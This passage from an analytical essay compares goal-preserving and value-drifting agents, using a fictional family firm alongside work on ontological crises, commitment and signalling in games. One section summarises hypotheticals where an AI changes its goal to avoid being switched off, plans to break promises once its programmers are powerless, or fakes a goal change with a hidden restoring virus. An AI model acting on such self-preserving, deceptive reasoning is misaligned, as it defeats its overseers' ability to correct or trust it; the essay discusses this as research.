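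The cautious agent doesn't have to refuse everything, however. Suppose a young Marsh called Edith has never read the founder's letters and cares about her cousins only because she grew up with them. She could spend a year at a firm in London and learn enough to make the family's firm 10% more valuable. There is a 5% chance that she will come back caring only about London. For the cousins, the value of sending her is

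0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045

times what they would otherwise have, if she would give them nothing after such a change. So Edith should go. If she had ten such opportunities, taking them all would give the cousins about 1.55 times as much on average, even though there would be a 40% chance that she stopped caring about them along the way.

An experience that increases an agent's resources by a fraction g is worth the risk if the chance of losing its goal is below g/(1 + g). For a gain of 10%, this is about 9%. If the risk in London were 10%, Edith should stay at home. A Pell in her position would go whether the risk was above or below 9%, and after ten years of such choices the Pells' firm would be about 2.6 times as large as the Marshes'. An agent that refuses any risk to its values would fall behind in both cases.

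This is a real disadvantage for agents whose goals exist only in their habits. An agent with a separate record of its goal can send Edith to London while the aunt keeps control of the money. If Edith changes, the agent loses an employee but keeps its purpose. Without the aunt, Edith could still put part of her savings in a trust for the cousins before she left. This would protect the cousins if she had a change of heart, but it would leave her with less to invest in London.

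Edith could also test the experience in small pieces. Millgram recommends this for a different purpose: someone who wants something big but suspects it will disappoint them can first try the parts most likely to disappoint. Edith could spend a month in London and see whether she still writes home. But a month may be too short for the change she fears, and the change might also affect how she judges it. If she stopped caring about her cousins, she might not regard this as a loss.

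That makes it hard for her to estimate the risk by introspection. Millgram thinks people also learn what matters from other people's testimony, and here testimony may be better than her own judgement. She could find people who left the county for London ten years ago and ask their cousins how often they visit.

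## What if new knowledge overturns the terms in which a goal is stated?

Edith might also come home from London as fond of her cousins as ever, but no longer sure who should count as a cousin. Suppose the founder told the firm in his letters to support "everyone who carries my blood", and Edith has spent her year studying genetics. Parents pass on DNA, not blood, and the share that comes from the founder roughly halves with each generation, until some of his remote descendants carry none of it. The firm has never paid his brother's grandson, who shares about an eighth of the founder's DNA, but it pays a pension to a great-great-great-grandchild of the founder who shares about a thirty-second.

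Nobody at the firm wants anything new, but the founder stated his goal in terms of a mistaken theory of heredity. His family now has to decide what the same goal would be under the correct theory.

### Four squares that turn out to be five

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains and what states the world can be in. His opening example is an agent whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and which models temperature as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and it can't plan until it works out what it is supposed to keep constant.

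An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its sensory inputs, which don't depend on its theory of what causes them. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want the agent to change the world, and an agent that cares about a signal may tamper with it. Similarly, a firm that only wanted thank-you letters from the cousins could write the letters itself.

He proposes translating the goal instead. He considers simple models with a limited number of hidden states. The agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent sees something that depends on that state. Let U(t) be the value of state t in the old model. De Blanc looks for a map φ that matches each state s of the new model to one or more old states, with probabilities. The value of s is then the average value of its matches:

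U′(s) = Σ φ(t given s) × U(t)

To find φ, his program also uses a second map that runs from the old model to the new one. It starts with random maps and keeps adjusting both so that each model can stand in for the other:

1. It translates a new state into the old model.
2. It uses the old model to predict what an action will do.
3. It translates the prediction back and compares it with what the new model predicts directly.
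4. It does the same in the other direction, and also checks that matching states would look alike to the agent.

The names of the states play no part in this. Only their behaviour matters.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The third column below shows how the best map from ten runs translates its goal, and the last column applies the same map to a goal he didn't consider:

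| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the old third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over unchanged, and the agent should go to the new right end, as most people would expect. The other goal is harder because the old third square was two steps from the left end and one step from the right, and no square in the new corridor is both. Under the map, the best choice is the fourth square, which is right if the agent wanted to be near the right-hand door. If it wanted to be two steps from the left-hand door, it should stand in the middle. Under the old model, the agent had no reason to decide which of these it wanted.

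The middle square also loses the most information in translation. If we translate it into the old model and back, we return to the middle square only 28% of the time. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. His program also settled on different maps from different starting points, so two agents with the same goal and the same discovery might translate the goal differently.

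### When nothing matches

A new model may contain nothing much like what the agent wanted. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it fully understands human consciousness and finds that there are no souls. De Blanc's method would still return the best available match, but that match might be very poor.

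Tegmark thinks the problem is general. A capable agent has reason both to keep its goals and to improve its model of the world, and a better model may show that the goals are undefined. He suspects that "maximise the meaningfulness of human life" could prove undefined too, like a goal that refers to souls. He considers only goals expressed purely in physical quantities safe from this, and he knows of none that would also be desirable.

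One of his candidates for a definable goal is the fraction of all matter that takes the form of a particular organism. The Locusts want something close to this, so new physics may be less of a problem for them than for the Eudaimonians, who want rich and happy lives. But new physics can make even a physical goal ambiguous. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site about mathematics and AI, considers an agent that wants as much diamond as possible and defines diamond as carbon atoms that each bond with four others. When the agent discovers that atoms have nuclei, it must decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, still counts. A Locust would likewise have to decide whether its mutated offspring still count as Locusts.

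Tegmark also points out that people often change their goals as they grow wiser, and sees hints that more intelligent people do so more readily. He gives no data for this, and people rarely try to guard their goals. He adds that people use contraception to defeat the "goal" their genes gave them, and thinks an AI that understood itself might find its own goal just as banal. But most people never had the goal of spreading their genes, so the comparison better fits an AI that never acquired the goal its designers intended.

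### Is a new reading a new goal?

Sometimes the old goal referred to something real, and the new theory only explains what that thing is. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes hypothetical people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair that the universe contains only particles and no warmth, or conclude that warmth is real and they now know what it is made of. Arbital recommends the second response and suggests asking what these people would have valued if they had always known the truth. They would probably still have wanted warm baths.

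In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove when a concept is guaranteed to carry over like this. For example, in a gas that has settled to an even temperature, you can work out the temperature from either of two distant parts. Once you know it, you can learn nothing more about one part from the details of the other. If a different theory makes the same predictions about both parts and also accounts for everything they have in common, then anyone with that theory's account could work out the temperature from it. A concept that explains what the parts share but can't be worked out from each part separately has no such guarantee. The theorem also holds approximately when the conditions nearly hold.

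De Blanc's agent may therefore be able to find temperature in its quantum model, as long as both models make the same predictions about the gas in the room. The theorem doesn't help with souls, because no observation can show whether a soul has reached heaven. Even for temperature, the theorem guarantees only that the quantum model contains the information. The agent still has to find that information and decide to keep caring about temperature.

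Arbital accepts that this last step is a real choice. Someone who stops valuing warmth is as consistent as someone who now values moving particles, so wanting to be consistent doesn't settle which of them a confused person should become. There are more options if the person built a theory on the mistake. Suppose they had decided that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made heat good. They could give up, look for whatever is most like caloric, or go back to liking warmth as they did before the theory. If a founder wanted to please a god and his grandchildren don't believe in one, they too could give up, look for the nearest thing to a god, or ask what he cared about before he put it in religious terms.

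"Blood" also has several readings. It could mean descent, which keeps every pensioner on the list, or shared DNA, which adds the brother's grandson. Or the founder may have meant the people he thought of as family. He had four children to provide for in 1890 and never needed to choose between these meanings. Arbital makes a similar point about whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once people know that minds have parts, they have to decide which parts matter, and that decision determines how much they should care about chimpanzees.

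*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) suggests a formal test of whether two goals are the same. Goals that differ in form can share a meaning if they rank policies in the same order. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" nearly share a meaning in this sense. The test works well while an agent's beliefs stay the same, but a change of beliefs also changes how the agent ranks policies. The Marshes preferred making saddles to making car seats until cars arrived, and their goal never changed. If Edith's discovery changes which policies the family prefers, the ranking alone won't show whether its goal has changed too.

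In *Fully autonomous AI* (2019), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that a general AI may well change its final goal as it comes to understand the world and itself. He thinks the opposite view rests on questionable assumptions about what goals are. He is right at least that an old goal doesn't always determine how it should be restated in new terms, but it can still rule out some restatements. If the founder's purpose fits both descent and DNA, the Marshes are as faithful to it as they can be whichever they choose. But they would have drifted if they decided that "blood" means the firm's shareholders.

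### What must an agent protect while it decides?

The Marshes can compete and gather influence before they settle this, since money will be useful whichever reading they choose. But a pension can't help someone who starved while they were deciding, so in the meantime they may have to support everyone who might count.

Suppose the extra pensions cut the firm's growth from 6% a year to 5%. If the Marshes decide after ten years and the cost then stops, their firm will stay 9% smaller than the Pells', but if they never decide, the gap will keep growing. They can reduce the cost by protecting information as well as people. For example, storing the parish registers and a few DNA samples costs very little, and without them the family might not be able to apply the reading it eventually chose.

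The Eudaimonians could likewise send out their probes with an instruction to work out later what a happy life is. But unlike the Locusts, these probes couldn't dismantle a planet along the way for fuel if creatures on it might turn out to matter.

Taking time to decide also has benefits. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that, under broad conditions, an agent should expect to gain by clarifying its values before it acts. Suppose an option seems worth 10, but has two versions worth 8 and 12. An agent that can't tell them apart may get either, while one that can will choose the 12. In their own example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, until they realise one wants the seeds and the other the rind. The proof assumes that the agent doesn't expect further thought to make the option look better or worse on average. It concerns options that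 can be divided into more specific ones, so it doesn't establish what the soul-saving AI should do. In a race, the gain must also outweigh the time lost.

### Does a drifting agent have it easier?

An agent whose values drift doesn't need to translate its old goal faithfully into new terms. If a discovery showed that what the Pells meant by "growth" made no sense, they could pick any convenient substitute, and nobody at the firm would check it against the original.

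*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016), a blog essay, makes a much stronger claim for drift. It argues that people survive upheavals in their worldview because their values are loose. A person considers the change through many moods and perspectives, some of which offer a way to carry on, and the person's values shift as these merge. If minds can survive such upheavals only in this way, any mind capable of pioneering science must be open to value drift, and an AI rigidly devoted to making paperclips could not do the science it needed to become dangerous.

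The essay offers no evidence that this is the only way, and de Blanc's agent is a small counterexample because it replaced its model but kept its goal. An agent can also learn a new theory before it knows what to value in it. Edith, for example, could finish a degree in genetics while the question of the pensions was still unresolved.

People often pursue their goals without translating them into the terms of new knowledge. Thomas Colthurst (2013) observes that evolution gave him a liking for sugar, a fear of spiders, and a brain that mostly believes the world is a quantum wave-function, but no adequate way to translate those likes and fears into wave-function terms. He can still avoid spiders. People use their everyday picture of the world to choose and the scientific one to predict, which causes almost no trouble until they meet a case that the everyday picture can't classify.

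An agent that can't update its basic picture of the world can fail disastrously. Arbital describes a diamond-making agent that can consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms. When it sees evidence of quantum physics, the simplest explanation it can consider is that a gigantic computer made of such atoms is simulating quantum physics. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation. Its actions are hard to predict, but it probably wouldn't make many diamonds in our world.

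An agent whose goal is defined in terms of souls may still have reason to compete after concluding that souls almost certainly don't exist. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that they do, all its reasons for acting come from that possibility, because nothing it does matters to it otherwise. It may gather influence as eagerly as before, then use it to pursue its goal in case souls exist.

How much this problem hinders an agent depends partly on how often it arises. Arbital predicts that an agent will face it long before discovering new physics, whenever it finds a more efficient way to represent what it already knows. A commenter on the article replies that the problem comes from writing a goal directly into a model of the world. An agent that learned from experience what a "programmer" is could use the same method to find programmers in its new model. The Marshes, for example, learned who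 their cousins were at Christmas dinners, and they will recognise them whatever Edith says about DNA. If the commenter is right, ordinary learning takes care of most translation, and only the borderline cases need extra work.

Nobody seems to have compared agents that translate their goals with agents whose values drift. Researchers have studied how learning agents cope with sudden changes, such as a door that used to need one key and now needs two. But *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) assumes that the agent's mission stays the same after the change, so it can't show what an agent would lose by translating its goal. Researchers could measure this by running a contest between steady and drifting agents, overturning both agents' models of the world during the contest, and varying how often they did so.

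## Can having a different goal pay because others react to it?

The Marshes could settle what "blood" meant without any customer or competitor noticing, but outsiders sometimes find out what an agent wants and treat it accordingly. A firm might then copy every move its rival makes and still do worse, because people respond differently to the two firms' motives.

### The yard by the railway

Suppose the Marshes own a yard by the railway that is worth 10 to them. A neighbour called Crane could move his carts in and claim it. If they fight him, the dispute makes the yard useless to everyone and costs each side 2:

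| What happens | Marshes get | Crane gets |
|---|---|---|
| Crane stays away | 10 | 0 |
| Crane moves in and the Marshes give way | 0 | 10 |
| Crane moves in and the Marshes fight | −2 | −2 |

If the Marshes care only about these payoffs, they will give way, because fighting would lower their payoff from 0 to −2. Crane can work this out, so he moves in.

The Pells own a similar yard, but over the years they have come to love revenge for its own sake and would gladly give up more than 2 to get it. Crane knows this and leaves them alone, so the Pells keep their 10 and never have to take revenge.

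Once Crane's carts are in the yard, no change of strategy can help the Marshes. If they copy the Pells and fight, they get −2. The Pells do better because of what Crane believed before he chose. The policy "fight anyone who moves in" is worth 10 to a family if Crane expects them to follow it and −2 if he doesn't, so influence no longer depends on the policy alone.

Crane stays away if he thinks a fight is likely enough. If he puts the chance at q, he expects to get 10(1 − q) − 2q from a robbery, which is below 0 when q is above 5/6. A family that loves revenge is worse off for it if Crane can't tell. Suppose vengeful families are so rare that Crane robs everyone he can't read, and he recognises a vengeful family with probability k. Such a family gets 12k − 2 on average, which is better than the Marshes' 0 only if k is above 1/6.

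It also doesn't matter how the Pells came to love revenge. A family that had loved it since 1890 and protected that goal from change would have kept its yard too.

### Deciding before the threat comes

The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of reasoning famous in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. His later lecture *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command* describes a similar conflict within one person. Someone on a high diving board may not want to jump, although they wanted to earlier and would have chosen to jump if they could have made a binding decision then. The Marshes' choice also changes over time, but for a different reason. In January they would choose to fight any intruder, because that would keep intruders away, and in June they would choose to give way. They want the same thing in both months, but by June it is too late to deter Crane.

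Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives a more dramatic example. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man obeys, the robber may kill the whole family anyway, because they could identify his car. So the man takes a drag that makes him temporarily insane. He tells the robber that he loves his children and therefore wants them killed. Threats and torture can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber can only run away.

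Parfit calls this rational irrationality, because it was rational to take the drug even though what the man does under its influence is irrational. The man took it for his children's sake, and it soon wears off, so someone who guarded his goals carefully could do the same.

An agent can benefit from being trusted, just as it can from being feared. The economist Robert Frank (1987) observes in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that a blush may give away a lie, but a reputation for blushing can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. In his model, useful tastes are those that bind people to actions they will later find unattractive, such as keeping a promise when they would gain by breaking it.

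Parfit points out that it might be better still to seem trustworthy and break some promises in secret. Someone who could do this perfectly would get the benefits of a conscience without its constraints, so the advantage of really having one depends on how hard it is to fake. He suggests that cheap and accurate lie detectors might make faking harder.

### What selection favours when motives are visible

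In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way to study this, now called the indirect evolutionary approach. In this approach, people choose the actions that best satisfy their preferences. Those actions bring them money, offspring or some other kind of success, and the preferences of the most successful people spread. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, uses it to explain why people harm those who have harmed them, even when it is too late to prevent the damage. In the story of the yard, selection would favour vengeful families as long as Crane could recognise them.

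Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove a much more general result in *What to maximize if you must*. They consider games in which players choose an amount from a continuous range, such as how many seats to make, and can see each other's preferences. In almost every such game, a player gains by wanting something slightly different from its real payoff.

One of their examples involves overconfidence. Suppose a firm that makes x seats a day while its rival makes y earns x(14 − x − 0.8y). The Pells may overrate the profit on each of their seats by 2:

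| | Pells make | Marshes make | Pells earn | Marshes earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm overrates its seats | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| The Pells do, and the Marshes know | 6.2 | 4.5 | 25.9 | 20.5 |
| The Pells do, but the Marshes don't know | 6 | 5 | 24 | 21 |

When the Marshes know that the Pells will flood the market, they cut their own production, and this more than makes up for the Pells' mistake. If the Marshes don't know, the Pells make too many seats.

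To see why this is so common, let f(τ) be what a player really earns when it has a bias of size τ. The effect of a tiny bias is:

f′(0) = effect of the player's own changed action + effect of the rival's changed action

The first term is zero, because a player that was already doing the best it could loses almost nothing from a tiny change. The second term is almost never zero. For example, if the Pells overrate each seat by 0.1, they lose 0.0025 if the Marshes don't respond, but gain 0.093 overall if the Marshes do.

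This is weaker evidence for drift than it may look, because the bias has to go in the right direction to help. If the Marshes can see the bias, the Pells earn 25.7 when they overrate each seat by 1 and 23.8 when they underrate it by 1. A random change, equally likely to go either way, would leave them with about 24.8 on average, less than the 25 they started with.

The advantage of overconfidence also shrinks as rivals become overconfident. Heifetz and colleagues report that selection in this game leads every player to the same degree of overconfidence. With these numbers, each firm overrates its seats by about 1.8 and earns 21.7, less than if neither were overconfident. But if only one firm gave up its bias, it would earn just 20.9.

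### What survives when nobody can see?

If players can't see each other's preferences at all, however, caring only about real payoffs is stable in several models that Heifetz and colleagues mention, including a 2007 model by the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya. When preferences are visible in the 2007 model, a population that cares only about real payoffs can be unstable if it is stuck with a result worse for everyone than another they could reach together. When preferences are hidden, stable behaviour has to be a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody could get a better real payoff by acting differently while everyone else stayed the same.

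In the story of the yard, Crane would then treat a few vengeful families like everyone else, and their love of revenge would leave them with −2 where others got 0. But if more than five-sixths of families were vengeful, he would leave everyone alone. Every family would get 10, so selection would no longer maintain the love of revenge. If the share of vengeful families fell below five-sixths by chance, Crane would start robbing people again, and the remaining vengeful families would do worse than the peaceful ones.

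Most real cases lie in between. Heifetz and colleagues also studied the overconfidence game with players who saw only a noisy signal of each other's biases. Selection still didn't eliminate the biases, as long as the signal's error was limited. They couldn't prove this for games in general, because a game with uncertain preferences often has many equilibria, and it is unclear which one the players will reach.

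How much a signal reveals may matter more than how often people receive it. Dekel and colleagues found that even a rare signal can destabilise an equilibrium if it fully reveals the other player's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium stays stable, however often the signal arrives. (An equilibrium is strict if anyone who departed from it alone would do worse.)

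For example, suppose every workshop uses an old size of bolt. Two workshops that trade earn 1 each if both use the old size, 2 each if both use a new size, and 0 if their bolts don't match. A few newcomers would like to switch. If they sometimes recognise each other with certainty, they can use the new size together and the old size with everyone else, so they earn slightly more than average. But if only one workshop in a thousand is a newcomer, and the only clue to which ones are newcomers is right 60% of the time, a workshop that looks like a newcomer has only about a 0.15% chance of being one. Switching would then almost always earn nothing.

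### An AI that rewrites its own goal

Two of Bostrom's four exceptions to goal preservation depend on other agents: they may see what an agent wants, or they may have preferences about what it wants. Omohundro had earlier suggested that an AI system might add a taste for revenge to its goals and reveal this to a potential attacker. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, develop this idea. They expect an AI system to change its own utility function mainly when three conditions hold:

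1. The system expects to do better by its old goal if it changes.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can see at least part of its goal.

Miller and colleagues argue that the first condition can be met because changing a goal can itself be part of the behaviour that best serves it. This seems paradoxical, since an agent could apparently adopt the new behaviour and keep its old goal. But they imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will shoot you, and destroy everything you value, unless you change what you want. Changing only your behaviour would not satisfy him, because the scan would show that you still had the old goal.

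They also describe an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its programmers worry that it will grow powerful enough to harm them, so they may turn it off. A promise to look after them won't help, because the system would break it once they were no longer a threat. So it changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes. It will make fewer paperclips than it could have without interference, but more than if they turned it off.

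Changing a goal could also help in bargaining. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. But if both agents felt this way, they would get nothing. An agent could make itself hate giving in to blackmail, though it would have trouble defining blackmail in a way that excludes a shop charging the normal price for a coffee.

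Honesty isn't always an advantage either, even when everyone can see it. In another of their examples, an AI system defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if he is unsure he will only raid the fields. If the system can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If a raid means a loss of 3 and the castle's destruction a loss of 10, the honest system loses 5 on average, while one that everyone knows might lie loses only 3.

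An agent can agree to every change in a series and still end up with a goal opposed to its original one. Suppose a system that wants paperclips and a system that wants thumbtacks form an alliance, and both agree to value the two equally. They then meet a powerful system that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Judging by their current goal, they may agree, because the extra thumbtacks would make up for the lost paperclips. The paperclip system would then hate the only thing it originally wanted. To prevent this, it could include in its first change a rule against any later change that would be worse by its original goal. It must also reassure its allies, who will trust its new goal less if it can easily change again.

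Others will also check whether the system has really changed its goal. It might only pretend to change, or hide a virus in its own code that restores the old goal later. Even a system that had really changed might have to use resources to search for such a virus. The need for these checks makes changing goals less attractive, particularly when trust is hard to establish.

Miller and colleagues think intense competition could move systems much further from their original goals. They imagine many AI systems that have the same technology and die if they fall even slightly behind. The systems meet in pairs and can cooperate reliably only if each shows that its goals favour cooperation. Suppose a system gives a fraction p of its concern to goals that lead others to cooperate with it, and the rest to its original goals. If a higher p always brings more resources, competition will push p towards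 1, and a system that keeps its original goals will not survive.

Such systems might agree to limit p, but each would fear that the others were cheating. They might also end up with almost identical goals, though Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility. Goals could stay different if, for example, aggressive systems do well among passive ones but badly among each other, since both kinds could then survive.

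Others' reactions to an agent's goals are a serious problem for a fixed-goal agent, because each small change in goals gives its rivals an advantage that it can't get by acting differently. But this holds only if others can see an agent's goals and there is no easier way to earn trust.

### Partners with limited wants

Some goals may make an agent a better partner even if those goals never change. In online debates about AI, some people argue that agents with several limited wants are easier to cooperate with than agents that want as much as possible of one thing. For example, an animal that has drunk enough stops looking for water, and others can predict when it will be thirsty again.

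Suppose the Marsh founder wanted a pension of a fixed size for each cousin and nothing more. A supplier could guess that the Marshes might cheat him only when they were short of money for the pensions. If the founder had instead wanted the largest possible fund in a hundred years, the family might keep its agreements for forty years and then break one because it calculated that this would make the fund slightly larger. The supplier would have to understand the family's whole plan to predict this. He might therefore offer better terms to a family that wanted only the pensions.

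Critics reply that the ambitious family could behave like the modest one almost all the time and consider breaking an agreement only when a rare opportunity arose. Ambitious agents could also set up institutions to help them cooperate with each other. A rival that knows exactly when the modest family will stop competing can take advantage of this, for example by paying its pensions in return for the rest of the market.

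Defenders of limited wants answer that rivals can also exploit an ambitious agent's mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured which disadvantage is larger. Either way, the argument supports having particular goals, not letting goals drift.

### Contracts that bind

The Marshes may be able to protect their yard without coming to value revenge. Suppose they deposit 3 with a solicitor, who must give the money to charity if they ever let an intruder keep the yard. Giving way would then cost them 3 and fighting only 2, so they would fight. Crane therefore stays away, and they keep both the yard and the deposit. They have the same protection as the Pells and still want only what the founder wanted.

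Several things have to go right for this to work:

- Crane must learn about the contract before he moves in.
- The solicitor must be able to tell whether the Marshes gave way, and must resist bribes and threats.
- The Marshes must be unable to cancel the contract once Crane has arrived.
- They must sign it before Crane makes a similar commitment of his own. If he has already promised to forfeit a fortune unless he takes the yard, their contract could lead both sides into a fight.

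Contracts also don't help against a threat that nobody foresaw. Two civilisations with no court to enforce a contract between them would need another way to bind themselves, such as a machine that neither could turn off.

Heifetz and colleagues note that their theorem also applies to delegates, so in almost every game of the kind they study, a player gains by hiring someone with suitably different preferences to play for it. The Marshes could let a hot-tempered cousin run the yard, but this would work only if the aunt couldn't overrule him. Otherwise Crane would expect her to do so as soon as his carts arrived. Her power to replace the foreman protected the founder's purpose when he hated rust, but here that power would make the cousin's temper useless.

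### Keeping to a plan

Perhaps the Marshes could simply decide in January to fight and then do it. In *Assure and Threaten*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1994) defends something like this with an example adapted from David Hume. A farmer needs help with his harvest next week, and his neighbour will need help a week later. The farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he won't suffer if he takes the help and gives none in return. The neighbour knows this and is a good judge of sincerity, so he will help only if the farmer sincerely assures him that he will return the favour.

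A farmer who always does whatever is best from that moment on can't give this assurance, because he knows he won't keep it, so he has to harvest alone. Gauthier argues that the farmer should compare whole courses of action. He can't give a sincere assurance while planning to break it. His best available course is to give the assurance and keep it, and this gives him a reason to help when the time comes.

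Threats are harder to defend in this way. Suppose the farmer gains 5 from his neighbour's help and loses 2 by returning it. If he keeps his word, he ends up with 3, which is better than the 0 he would have had without the agreement. But if the Marshes threaten to fight and Crane moves in anyway, carrying out the threat leaves them with −2, which is worse than if they had never made it. Gauthier argued in the 1980s that it could be rational to carry out a failed threat, but by 1994 his theory supported only assurances.

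Philosophers have mostly discussed such threats in connection with nuclear weapons. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains*, describes the paradox that it may be right to intend to retaliate but wrong to do it, since retaliation would only add useless harm. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, discusses Mark Vorobej's objection to Gauthier. According to the objection, even if we should judge acts by the dispositions behind them, the best disposition after an attack is one that doesn't retaliate. A rational agent can foresee this, so Vorobej concludes that it can't sincerely intend, before the attack, to retaliate.

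Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues against Gauthier's earlier view with a story about two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other, who makes himself ignore all threats because that is the only way to stay free. The first person then mistakenly threatens to kill them both unless the victim hands over a coconut. Parfit thinks it was rational for the victim to become someone who ignores threats, but that it would be irrational for him to ignore this one and die, particularly if rescuers have just landed on the beach.

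In a contest for influence, whether an agent would really do something, and whether others can tell, matters more than whether the act counts as rational. The Marshes would keep their yard if they could reliably stick to a plan and Crane knew it. The philosophical arguments matter here mainly because they might persuade the Marshes to abandon the plan when Crane arrives, and Crane might expect this.

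Some newer theories are meant to build this kind of reliability into the way an agent makes decisions. Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, an agent chooses as if it were deciding what its method of reasoning will do wherever someone uses or predicts it. If Crane accurately predicts how the Marshes reason, they do best to be a family that fights. But if he assumes, without ever looking closer, that every family gives way, fighting leaves them 2 worse off. An agent that follows such a theory needs other people to see how it makes decisions, though not what its goals are.

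### A change the old goal recommends

MacIntosh rejects Gauthier's argument but agrees that it can be rational to retaliate. He thinks it is a mistake to treat preferences as fixed. If having different preferences would serve an agent's present ones, it is rational for the agent to adopt them, and the agent will then want to retaliate. The Marshes could therefore decide, for the cousins' sake, to become a family that loves revenge.

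This would be an endorsed goal change. The Marshes would no longer have exactly the founder's goals, so a family that refuses every change on principle couldn't use this option. If that family also had no way to bind itself and couldn't keep to a plan, it would lose its yard to Crane. But a family that made only endorsed changes could get the same protection as the Pells without drifting into a love of growth.

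To do this, the Marshes have to see the danger before Crane acts, find a way to change what they want, and convince him that they have changed. He may doubt a temper they acquired the week he bought his carts. The change also has to be hard to undo, so they might still love revenge when that no longer helps them, or pursue it in ways that harm the cousins.

The Pells didn't need foresight. Their temper may also be more convincing, because nobody chose it for its effect on the neighbours. But they do nothing to keep it from changing, so Crane has to keep checking that they still have it. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a new generation of managers will lose interest in revenge. If Crane is certain of their temper today and hears nothing more, he will think there is a 90% chance of a fight next year and an 81% chance the year after. Since 81% is less than five-sixths, he will bring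 his carts in the second year.
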